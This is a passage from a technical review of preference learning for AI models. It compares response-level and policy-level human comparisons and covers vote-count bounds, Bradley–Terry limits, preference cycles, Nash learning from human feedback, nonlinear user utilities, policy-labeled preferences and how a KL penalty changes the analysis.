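$$i^* = \arg\max_i \min_{j \neq i} \mu(i, j),$$

the policy whose worst win rate is highest. Their theory assumes that one policy beats all the others, and requires the experiment to find it with an error probability of at most δ.

To eliminate a policy, it is enough to show that some other policy beats it. The cheapest way is to compare it with the opponent that beats it most clearly. Let $d_i$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that opponent's win rate and a fair coin. Combining Hu and colleagues' lower bound with their formula for the ideal allocation of votes gives

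$$\mathbb{E}[\text{votes}] \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta) \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{d_i},$$

where kl(δ, 1 − δ) is about 2.65 for δ = 0.05. With only two policies, the bound is about 530 votes for a win rate of 55% and 32 for a win rate of 70%. An experiment that does not know the gap in advance therefore cannot get far below Hoeffding's figures of 738 and 47.

The reduction in votes is larger with more policies. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. The quickest way to eliminate C is to compare it with B. The ideal experiment uses 94% of its votes to compare A with B, 6% to compare B with C, and none to compare A with C. It needs at least about 560 votes, only slightly more than comparing A with B alone would need.

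The experimenter doesn't know the win rates at the start, so the procedure, LLM-PO, estimates them as it goes:

1. It collects a few votes on each pair and estimates the win rates.
2. It works out the ideal allocation as if those estimates were correct.
3. It asks next about the pair that is furthest behind its ideal share, unless some pair has had too few votes for a reasonable estimate.
4. It stops when the evidence against every alternative winner passes a threshold, and picks the policy whose worst estimated win rate is highest.

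Hu and colleagues first simulated votes among 16 policies, where the best beat the runner-up only about 53% of the time. The formula above gives a minimum of roughly 2,100 votes, most of them between those two policies. LLM-PO found the best policy almost every time after a few thousand votes, whereas collecting 738 votes on every pair would take 88,560.

In the second simulation, each of 32 policies had six known features, and a Bradley–Terry model based on those features generated the votes. Every vote therefore gave some information about all the policies. LLM-PO stopped after about 6,500 votes on average, while the competing methods needed 15,000 to 23,000. In the 16-policy test, the stopping threshold was a common but unproven rule of thumb, although accuracy at the average stopping point was well above the required 95%.

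The third test used real responses from Llama 3 8B under six policies. The tasks included counting objects and unscrambling words, and each experiment had at most 60 or 90 votes. LLM-PO matched or beat the other methods on all four tasks. A program cast most of the votes by checking which answer was correct, and a language model judged the answers that the program could not check. The experiment provides no evidence about people's tastes, where the differences may be much smaller.

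### When the winner is worse on average

Even with unlimited votes, the winning policy may not be the one worth most to the user. Suppose a new version of the travel assistant gives replies worth 0.1 more to Ana on 60% of her prompts, but worth 1 less on the other 40%. If she always votes for the better reply, the new version wins 60% of the votes. Yet its average reward is lower by 0.34, since 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34.

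Noisy votes can correct this because they give some information about the size of a gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new version would win about 52% of the votes where it is slightly better and 27% where it is much worse. Its overall win rate would be 42%, so Ana would keep the old version.

But the correction is limited, because once a gap is large enough to make Ana's vote almost certain, making it larger hardly changes the win rate. A version whose reward is higher by 2 on 60% of prompts and lower by 4 on the rest wins 54% of the votes, although its average reward is 0.4 lower. Munos and colleagues also observe that maximising reward can conflict with winning votes even when the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes perfectly.

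The average is a better guide when the rewards measure something real, such as the harm of being sent to the wrong airport. Win rate is easier to defend when the size of a reward has no clear meaning. If the learner can choose any response to each prompt, and one fixed reward describes the user's tastes, the two measures agree, because the response with the highest reward also beats every other response. They can disagree when the learner must choose between finished policies that are good at different things.

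### Cycles among policies

Votes may also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ana is choosing among three assistants, and her prompts are split equally among cancellations, hotels and itineraries.

| Prompts | Best reply (worth 3) | Middle reply (worth 2) | Worst reply (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | A | B | C |
| Hotels | B | C | A |
| Itineraries | C | A | B |

If Ana always votes for the better reply, A beats B on two thirds of her prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. With Bradley–Terry noise, each win rate falls to 53%, but the cycle remains. The cycle occurs even though her tastes are consistent and all three assistants have an average reward of 2. The user in Shao and colleagues' model would call any two of them indistinguishable when comparing them as whole policies. Their model cannot produce a cycle because it gives every policy a single value.

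LLM-PO's guarantee does not cover this case, since no assistant beats both of the others. A learner could break the cycle by using A for cancellations, B for hotels and C for itineraries. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee et al., 2025) provides a method for learning such assignments. The method lets each language model's score depend on the prompt and measures confidence in the resulting rankings.

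Splitting up the prompts does not help if voters disagree about the same prompt. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of people compare three possible responses. Each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, response 2 beats response 1 with 65% of the votes, while response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 2 with 67.5% each.

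A single Bradley–Terry reward cannot represent this cycle. It gives response 1 a slightly higher score than the others, so the policy with the highest reward always gives response 1 and loses 65% of the votes to one that always gives response 2. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, response 2 would have the highest reward instead.

*Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

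$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This resembles LLM-PO's definition of the best policy, but π can now be any policy, including a random mixture of responses. We can think of the choice as a game in which two players each submit a policy and try to win the vote. The minimax theorem guarantees that this game has a solution, meaning a policy that cannot lose on average, just as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often cannot. In the example, the solution gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%. It wins exactly half the votes against each response, and its probabilities change only gradually as the groups grow or shrink.

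Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang, Liu and Jin with the first version of this approach, and Munos and colleagues developed it for language models. The approach uses a *preference model*, trained to predict which of two responses will win. The policy in training and an opponent policy each produce a response, and the reward is the predicted chance that the training policy's response wins. In practice, the method adds a KL penalty, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

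Munos and colleagues also point out that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses appear in the training data. A reward model must give each response one score, and when preferences form a cycle, that score depends on which alternatives people saw.

For one user whose preferences fit a single reward, Nash learning without a penalty adds little, because giving the best response to each prompt already solves the game. It matters more when the votes come from several people, or when one person's preferences between responses form a cycle. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences.

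## What each kind of comparison can and cannot reveal

Shao and colleagues claim that comparing single trajectories loses information that comparing policies would keep. Whether they are right depends on how the user chooses and what she values. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and she values a policy by its average reward, comparing responses reveals everything that comparing policies would. If her answers contain no errors and only give the order in which she ranks responses, they don't determine how she ranks some policies. If she cares about the mix of responses a policy produces, no method of scoring responses individually can express her preference.

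### When choices are noisy in a known way

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of times a user picks A over B gives the reward gap between them. These gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 and A is ahead of C by 2, even if nobody has compared A and C. A chain of comparisons that links all the responses to a prompt therefore determines every gap between them.

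Users normally compare responses to the same prompt, so they never show whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes this gap as an unknown offset for each prompt. The offset does not affect the ranking of policies. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π. For any two policies,

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \big[\pi(y|x) - \pi'(y|x)\big]\, r(x, y).$$

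Adding an offset c(x) to every reward for prompt x changes the inner sum by c(x) × (1 − 1) = 0, because each policy's response probabilities sum to 1. Response comparisons therefore determine the ranking of all policies that use only the linked responses, and asking someone to compare two such policies could only confirm it.

*ResponseRank* (2025) warns that if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

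Wang and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm. When a reinforcement learning program needs a reward for a new trajectory, the evaluator compares that trajectory with one fixed trajectory many times. The method then inverts the choice formula to convert the win rate into a reward, so a trajectory that wins 88% of the time gets a reward 2 higher than the fixed one. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can use these rewards to learn a near-optimal policy, with no more interaction with its environment than it would need with true rewards.

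The drawback is the number of questions needed. Wang and colleagues' bound on this number grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope of the choice curve, which relates the reward gap to the chance of being chosen. The slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5, which raises the bound about 1,400 times. They suspect that a finer analysis would lower the bound.

The learner must also know the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues show this with three outcomes, where the best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. Two different curves fit these figures, each with its own rewards:

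| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards under the Bradley–Terry curve | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 |
| Rewards under the other curve | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |

Now consider a policy that produces the best outcome 61% of the time and the worst 39% of the time. Its average reward is −0.024 under the first curve and 0.005 under the second, so the curves disagree about whether it beats the middle outcome. (The published proof prints the two percentages the other way round, and with those figures both curves favour the middle outcome.)

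The curve must also mean the same thing on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that almost everyone will choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same large gap, although getting the medical advice right matters far more.

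*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) states that a limit remains even when noise follows a Bradley–Terry model "with linear scores". This presumably means that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their utilities. Multiplying every utility on one prompt by ten then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the learner cannot tell which prompts matter most. If the log-odds instead equal the difference in utilities, the same multiplication changes those probabilities.

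### When answers give only an order

Even if a user never makes a mistake, her choices between single runs may not show which policy she prefers. In an example from Shao and colleagues, she chooses a good run over a mediocre one and a mediocre run over a bad one. These choices don't show whether she would prefer the mediocre run or an even chance of the other two. Wang and colleagues use the same construction to prove that even perfect knowledge of all comparisons between single runs can leave the best policy undetermined.

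Comparisons of lotteries reveal where the mediocre run's value lies between those of the bad and good runs. Suppose the user must choose between the mediocre run for certain and a lottery that gives the good run with probability p and the bad run otherwise. The p at which her preference switches is the value of the mediocre run, on a scale where the bad run is worth 0 and the good run 1. Ten questions locate this value to within about 0.001. Any policy with random results is a lottery of this kind, so comparing policies provides the same information.

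A user who makes fewer mistakes as the gap between items grows reveals more than one who makes none. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* covers both kinds of user with a single setting for how deliberate the rater is, which ranges from coin-flipping to error-free choice. In practice, there is no sharp line between the two kinds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user picks the worse item about once in 150 choices when the items' scores differ by 5, and about once in 22,000 when they differ by 10. From a few hundred answers, a learner can infer little more than the order of items that far apart.

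Ranking responses is enough if the policy can give the best response to every prompt. How much better one result is than another matters when the policy has to accept worse results in some cases to get better ones in others. An agent in an unpredictable environment faces this trade-off because it chooses its actions but not their outcomes. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) analyses a training rule that uses only comparisons. The rule ranks actions correctly when outcomes are certain, but when outcomes are random it can prefer an action with a worse average outcome.

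A similar constraint applies to language models, because training that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. They also prove that no algorithm given only rankings of responses can choose the most preferred model from every possible set of feasible models.

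Zhao and colleagues show how large the loss can be. They treat a trained model as a fixed collection of skills, and further training as learning which skill to use for which query. The model cannot distinguish all queries, so it has to use the same skill for many of them. They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm that uses noiseless comparisons, there is a utility function for which the result is worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills.

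The result concerns the worst case, in which the utility function is chosen to defeat the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues think the problem is most serious for cautious strategies, such as checking one's reasoning. Checking makes many answers slightly less tidy but saves a few from serious error, and counting wins gives those few large gains too little weight.

Policy comparisons are one way to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these amounts from five annotators, who reported that each answer took only 6–10% longer than an ordinary choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which response people preferred.

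That comparison favours the new method, which was trained to minimise squared error on the same kind of figures. The payments were also hypothetical. Bradley–Terry's logistic curve describes repeated judgements of one pair, whereas the spread of payments over thousands of pairs also depends on how much the pairs differ. Whitfill and Slocum's further argument against the model, that the payments do not follow the logistic distribution, is therefore weaker than it looks. Asking for amounts may also reduce accuracy. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, language models acting as judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when they compared two runs than when they scored each run separately.

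### How features can close the gap

Shao and colleagues assume that a user's preferences are linear in known objectives, which can make lotteries unnecessary. Suppose a good reply scores 4 for brevity and 1 for warmth, a mediocre reply scores 1 and 2, and a bad reply scores 0 on both. A user who prefers the good reply to the mediocre one must value warmth less than three times as much as brevity. A policy that gives the good and bad replies equally often averages 2 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth. She would prefer this policy to the mediocre reply only if she values warmth less than two thirds as much as brevity, so her preference for the good reply doesn't settle how she ranks the two.

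The learner can settle it by finding two single replies that pose the same tradeoff, such as one scoring (5, 1) and one scoring (3, 4). They differ by 2 in brevity and 3 in warmth, so she will choose the first exactly when she values warmth less than two thirds as much as brevity. With enough pairs that pose different tradeoffs, error-free answers about single replies can determine the ratio of her weights as precisely as answers about policies can. Such pairs are easier to find for a language model, which can write many variations of a reply, than for a route planner with three roads to choose from.

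The features must include whatever makes one prompt more important than another. Otherwise the learner may be unable to distinguish a spelling mistake from a medical error.

Adding features without limit brings the problem back. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale* that any reward function becomes linear if every state has its own feature, because the weights are then a list of rewards. The same is true if every response has its own feature, but each response's reward is then a separate unknown, and the order of the responses reveals no more about it than before. The problem goes away only when many responses share a few features.

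### When the user cares about the mix itself

Some users want a policy to give varied or balanced responses, or to be predictable. An average of response scores cannot make a mixed policy the single best choice. For one prompt,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;\le\; \max_y r(y),$$

and a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response reaches that maximum. A mixed policy can tie with it, but only if all the responses in the mix have the same top score. (A KL penalty can make a mixed policy strictly best, because the reference policy is itself mixed.)

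Suppose Dana judges the travel assistant by multiplying its average brevity by its average warmth. The short answer scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and the kind answer scores 1 for brevity and 3 for warmth, so always giving either one is worth 3 to her. Giving each half the time averages 2 on both, which is worth 4, so she strictly prefers the mix to always giving either answer.

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes Dana's way of judging from a similar one. If G is the vector of total rewards from one run and u is the user's utility function, the two criteria are

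$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big].$$

The first is the utility of the average outcome, and the second is the average utility of the outcomes. They are equal when u is linear, and can differ when it is not. If Dana multiplied the scores of each reply separately, every reply would be worth 3 and she would not care how the assistant mixed them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the two criteria disagree about which of two policies is better. Policy A averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and policy B averages 1, so A has the better average outcome. But A's utility is zero in every run, so B has the better average utility.

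Mertens and colleagues explain when each criterion makes sense. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and delay, while a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about how good her own outcome is likely to be. They argue that both concerns can arise in one problem. For example, a manager who assigns staff to work with toxic substances has to limit each day's dose, each month's total and the long-run average, but existing methods handle only one of these timescales at a time.

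The distinction also shows which attitudes to risk need policy comparisons. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the average utility of outcomes already takes risk into account. A traveller who dreads missing a flight can give late arrivals a very low score, and she will then prefer a steady route to an erratic one. Scores for single outcomes can express this preference, but they cannot express a dislike of a policy that switches unpredictably between two replies she finds equally good.

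Even a policy without randomness can satisfy a wish that no response score captures. Suppose a user asks how far her hotel is from the station and, in another conversation, how far it is from the airport. She does not mind whether the assistant uses kilometres or miles, as long as it uses the same unit both times. With equal weight on the two questions, any scores for the four possible answers give

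$$J(\text{km, km}) + J(\text{miles, miles}) = J(\text{km, miles}) + J(\text{miles, km}),$$

because each side contains each answer's score once. The two consistent policies therefore cannot both beat the two inconsistent ones. If she compares single answers, she will have no preference between kilometres and miles, and her wish for consistency will never appear.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that some sets of acceptable policies, some orderings of policies and some orderings of trajectories cannot come from any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on the earlier history. One such set is the policies under which an agent on a grid always moves in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They consider only deterministic policies, so this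 limit is separate from Dana's wish for a mix.

They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. But real users' preferences are not random, so these figures do not show how often people have preferences that Markov rewards cannot express.

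*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that adding information to the state can resolve one of Abel and colleagues' two main counterexamples. For example, if the state records which unit the assistant used before, a reward can favour using it again. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering with the same structure as the one over units. A nonlinear function of the total reward can express this ordering, but Markov rewards and regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a regularisation term to the reward, cannot. In the distance example, the assistant could earn a point for each answer in kilometres, and the user could prefer a total of 0 or 2 to a total of 1.

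Comparing either policies or sets of replies would show that Dana prefers the mix. Comparing sets can also train a model to give more varied responses. But the algorithm of Shao and colleagues could not use her answer, because it assumes that her utility is linear. Dana would call the always-short and always-kind assistants indistinguishable, and the algorithm would infer equal weights on brevity and warmth. With those weights, every mix of the two answers scores 4, so the algorithm might well recommend the always-short assistant, which is worth 3 to her when she could have 4. To serve Dana, a learner must both ask about policies and fit a nonlinear utility function, which may take many more questions.

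### When it matters which policy produced a run

People sometimes judge an unfinished run by what they expect to happen next. Suppose an assistant replies to a request for a new flight by asking which airport the user prefers. The question helps only if the assistant then uses the answer, so how the reply should be judged depends on the assistant's policy.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that ignoring this leads a learner to misread preferences. If it assumes that every run came from the best policy, it will attribute a poor result to bad luck in the environment when the real cause was a poor policy. Their method, PPL, records which policy produced each run and scores each step by

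$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi^*}(s).$$

The first term is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing with the policy π that produced the run. The second is the value of following the best policy π\* from the same state. An earlier method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), replaces the first term with $Q^{\pi^*}(s, a)$, as if the best policy took over after every step. Suppose the best policy can get 3 from the start of the flight conversation, and asking about the airport leads to 3 if the assistant uses the answer and 1 if it does not. CPL scores the question 0 in both cases, while PPL scores it 0 in the first and −2 in the second.

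Cho and colleagues work in a setting that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, with a weight α on this bonus. There they prove that

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s, a) - Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \alpha\, \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*;\, s, a),$$

where the right-hand side adds up the expected divergence between the two policies over the rest of the run, with later steps counting for less. This lets PPL train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

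The PPL experiments used six simulated tasks for a robot arm. The runs came either from similar policies or from a mixture that included policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. The dense data included a comparison for every pair of runs, while in the sparse data each run appeared in only one comparison. The table averages the reported success rates over the six tasks. P-IQL learns a reward function first, and imitation copies the preferred runs.

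| Source of the runs | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar policies, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL has the highest average in every row, although P-IQL beat it in 10 of the 24 individual results. Cho and colleagues also replaced the true policy labels with the guess that each run came from a policy certain to take exactly those actions. This hurt performance only slightly when the runs came from similar policies but much more when they came from mixed ones, which is expected if the labels carry useful information.

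However, a trained program made all the preference judgements by estimating regret, the quantity that PPL assumes people use. The experiments therefore show that policy labels help if people judge by regret, but they do not test whether people do so. Abel and colleagues cite some evidence from people. A 2017 study by MacGlashan and others found that the rewards people give a learning agent tend to depend on its whole policy and not only on its current state.

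A policy label cannot change the total reward of a finished response or conversation, because nothing remains to happen. Policy labels matter most for agents and for long conversations that users judge partway through. They can also help because a competent person's choice of runs is evidence of what is worth doing. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* reports lower regret when the learner knows how competent the rater behind an existing dataset was, which it treats as equivalent to knowing the policy that produced the data.

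### An experiment that could settle the question

An experimenter could find out how real users choose by asking the same people about both responses and policies. Nguyen and colleagues' study of CUPID nearly did this, as its 51 participants voted on single responses and later rated whole models. But each participant rated only the two models the competing systems had selected, which is too few to test whether the participant's votes predicted their judgements of policies.

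A better test would use an assistant with a fixed list of replies to each prompt, so that the experimenter knows what each policy does. Participants would first compare single replies, with some pairs repeated days apart. These answers would test the Bradley–Terry model directly. Under that model, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C about 88% of the time.

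They would then compare three policies: one that always gives reply A, one that always gives reply B, and one that gives each half the time. If people value policies by their average reward, anyone who prefers the mix to always-A must also prefer B to A. The share who prefer the mix to always-A and the share who prefer it to always-B should therefore add to 100%, however much people disagree about A and B. This holds even if their answers are noisy, provided the noise depends only on the gap in value and favours neither side. A total well above 100% would mean some people value variety for its own sake, and a total well below it would mean some dislike unpredictability. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 people per comparison would put each share within 10 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. People who like variety and people who dislike it could cancel out in the total,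 so some participants should answer the same questions many times.

If the total is close to 100%, the next step is to fit rewards to each person's choices between replies and use them to predict her choices between a policy that always gives middling replies and various mixtures of good and bad ones. If the predictions match her choices about as often as she agrees with herself on a repeated question, response comparisons are enough. If the predictions fail, but her switching points in a few of these lotteries predict her choices in others, then her choices between replies do not show how strongly she prefers one to another, and the learner needs policy comparisons or some other measure of preference strength. For preferences that span several prompts, such as the wish for consistent units, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that checks whether any Markov reward fits.

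The experimenter would also have to decide how to present the policies. Someone who tries the half-and-half assistant five times has about a 6% chance of seeing only one kind of reply, and someone who reads "50%" may not imagine what using it would be like. Half the participants could use the assistants for a few weeks while the other half read descriptions. If the two groups chose differently, the experimenter could not tell how much of the result came from people's preferences and how much from how they learned about the policies.

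## What the KL penalty changes

Shao and colleagues look for the policy with the highest value to the user, without penalising departures from a starting model. Developers of language models usually add a KL penalty, which changes what a learner has to know about the weights w. Small errors in the weights do less harm, but their overall size, which Shao and colleagues can leave undetermined, now affects the result.

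### Why small errors cost less

Without a penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring response every time. As w changes, the policy stays the same until two responses tie, and then it switches completely. With a penalty, there is exactly one best policy, which mixes all the responses the reference could give in proportions that change gradually with w. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response's probability stays within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability.

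Suppose a response y is worth ⟨w, φ(y)⟩ to the user, where φ(y) is a feature vector of length at most 1, and the learner trains the policy for the weights ŵ = w + Δ. Let F(w) be the highest penalised value that any policy can reach for the weights w:

$$F(w) = \beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\langle w,\,\phi(y)\rangle/\beta}.$$

The gradient of F at w is the average feature vector under the best policy for w. The curvature of F at w in the direction Δ is the variance of ⟨Δ, φ(y)⟩ under that policy, divided by β.

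The policy trained for ŵ has a penalised value of F(ŵ) under the weights ŵ. Under the true weights, its KL penalty is the same and only its reward changes, so its value is F(ŵ) − ⟨Δ, ∇F(ŵ)⟩. This is the height at w of the tangent to F at ŵ. The loss is therefore the gap between a curve and its tangent, which Taylor's theorem gives as half the curvature at some point w̃ between w and ŵ:

$$F(w) - F(\hat w) + \langle \Delta, \nabla F(\hat w)\rangle = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\tilde w}}\langle \Delta, \phi(y)\rangle \;\le\; \frac{|\Delta|^2}{2\beta}.$$

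The inequality holds because ⟨Δ, φ(y)⟩ always lies between −|Δ| and |Δ|. The loss also equals β times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the best one, a formula Kang derives in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*.

Without the penalty, the corresponding bound is linear. Let V be the value vector of the best policy and V̂ that of the policy chosen for ŵ. The chosen policy scores at least as well under ŵ, so ⟨ŵ, V − V̂⟩ ≤ 0 and the loss is

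$$\langle w, V - \hat V\rangle \;\le\; -\langle \Delta, V - \hat V\rangle \;\le\; 2|\Delta|.$$

For |Δ| = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the quadratic bound is 0.01 and the linear bound is 0.2. (The two figures measure different losses, because the penalised one does not count what the user gives up to stay near the reference.)

The linear bound also holds with a penalty, so the quadratic bound improves on it only when |Δ| is less than 4β. For an error of 0.1, β must be above 0.025. As an example of the advantage disappearing, suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, a user prefers one of them by 0.05, and the learner estimates that she prefers the other by 0.05.

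| β | Share of the better reply, correct weights | Share of the better reply, learned weights | Loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.012 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.049 | 0.125 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | none |

The last column uses the variance in the formula, which is at most 0.0025 here. At β = 0.01, the policy switches almost as sharply as it would without a penalty and loses almost as much.

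### Strength as well as direction

Multiplying w by a positive number does not change which response scores highest, so without a penalty only the direction of w matters. With a penalty, doubling w has the same effect on the policy as halving β. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes each policy by a single vector that corresponds to w/β.

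If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, β = 1 and the reward gap is 1, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. For a second user whose w is twice as large, the share is 88%. A learner that finds the right direction for the second user's w but only half its size would give that user the better response 73% of the time, lowering the penalised value by 0.083.

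Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the strength of a user's preferences from her choices because she makes fewer mistakes as the gap between two options grows. In Shao and colleagues' model, we can infer it only in units of the threshold ε, because doubling both w and ε leaves every answer the same. Carla, with weights (2, 1) and a threshold of 0.3, answers exactly like a commuter with weights (4, 2) and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the reference policy follows the fast plan and the scenic plan equally often, and β = 10. Carla should then get the fast plan 69% of the time and the other commuter 83% of the time, but no number of policy comparisons can distinguish them.

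A designer could set β to a fixed multiple of ε, and both commuters would then get the same policy. This assumes that people who notice smaller differences also care more about them. The Bradley–Terry model involves a similar assumption, because a user who chooses carefully gets larger fitted weights, and so a policy further from the reference, than a distracted user with the same tastes.

The difficulty comes from the error-free threshold, not from comparing policies. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* models a user who compares the utilities of two policies with random noise added to each. If the learner knows how large the noise is, it can infer how much better she finds one policy from how often she prefers it.

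Some methods for language models leave strength out of the weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a single model that takes w as an input and covers every set of non-negative weights that sum to one. All users then have the same total weight, so a designer who adds a penalty must express differences in strength another way, for instance through β. MPG-DPO, the method in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, rescales every difference between two responses' scores to length 1 before working out which weightings fit the user's choices. This keeps only the direction of each difference, so strength can enter only when the DPO update fits the policy to the same choices.

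### Can policy comparison carry over to language models?

Shao and colleagues' algorithm relies on a policy with zero value, on ratios of values that are never negative, and on mixtures whose value is the average of their parts' values. All three assumptions fail if users judge policies by KL-penalised value.

For a chatbot, "do nothing" means giving a blank reply. Suppose the reference does this one time in a million. A policy that always gives a blank reply then has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference, so its penalised value at β = 1 is −13.8. The reference has no penalty and is worth 1.7 to Ana.

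If the learner subtracted 1.7 from every policy's value to measure its gain over the reference, some gains could be negative. Even before any penalty, always giving the short answer gains Ana 0.8, while always giving the kind answer loses her 0.2. The ratio of the second to the first is −0.25, which is outside the range the algorithm searches, 0 to 2k.

Shao and colleagues' guarantee for the choice of benchmark also fails. They prove that some specialist is worth at least 1/k of the best policy, but their proof requires values that are never negative. Suppose the reference has the value vector (2, 2), the specialists for the two objectives have (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a compromise policy has (2.5, 2.5). For a user who weights both objectives at 1, the compromise gains 1 over the reference and each specialist loses 1.

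The penalised value of a mixture of policies is not generally the average of their penalised values, because the KL divergence is not linear. At β = 1, always giving the short answer has a penalised value of 0.89 for Ana and the reference policy has 1.70, so the average is 1.30. But a policy that follows each of them half the time gives the short answer 60% of the time and has a penalised value of 1.72, higher than either. A binary search that assumes the average would lead us to misinterpret her answers.

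However, Ana has no reason to subtract the penalty when she judges an assistant, because she cares only about the replies and the penalty is the designer's precaution against errors in the learned reward. A learner can therefore ask her to compare policies by their ordinary value, estimate w from her answers, and apply the penalty only when it computes the final policy. The value of a mixture is then a weighted average of its policies' values, as before, and the ratios are non-negative as long as a blank reply is worth zero to her and no policy is worth less.

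With this arrangement, much of the original guarantee still holds if the strength of w comes from another source. The proof bounds the error in every policy's estimated value, on a scale where the benchmark is worth 1. A policy's KL penalty is the same under the true and estimated weights, so it cancels when we compare the policy's scores under the two. The loss in penalised value is therefore at most twice the error bound, multiplied by the benchmark's true value.

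For a single prompt, the quadratic bound shrinks faster as the user becomes more discerning. If no policy's value is wrong by more than a, the loss is at most a²/(2β). Since a shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/3), this bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3). Halving it requires a user who is 2.8 times as discerning, compared with eight times for a bound proportional to a.

A few noisy choices between single responses could be enough to estimate preference strength. For pairs with a true reward gap of 1, a hundred choices estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.23, and twenty choices with a standard error of 0.50. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often and β = 1, these errors lower the KL-penalised objective by about 0.005 and 0.025 on average. A rough estimate is enough because the loss grows with the square of the error.

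The practical obstacles are harder to remove. Shao and colleagues compute value vectors from a known process, but a developer would have to estimate them by sampling and scoring replies. The developer would also have to train several specialist models. Training them without a KL penalty risks the high-scoring mistakes that the penalty is meant to prevent, but with the penalty a specialist may not reach the highest possible score on its own objective, and the argument for the benchmark would then need a new proof.

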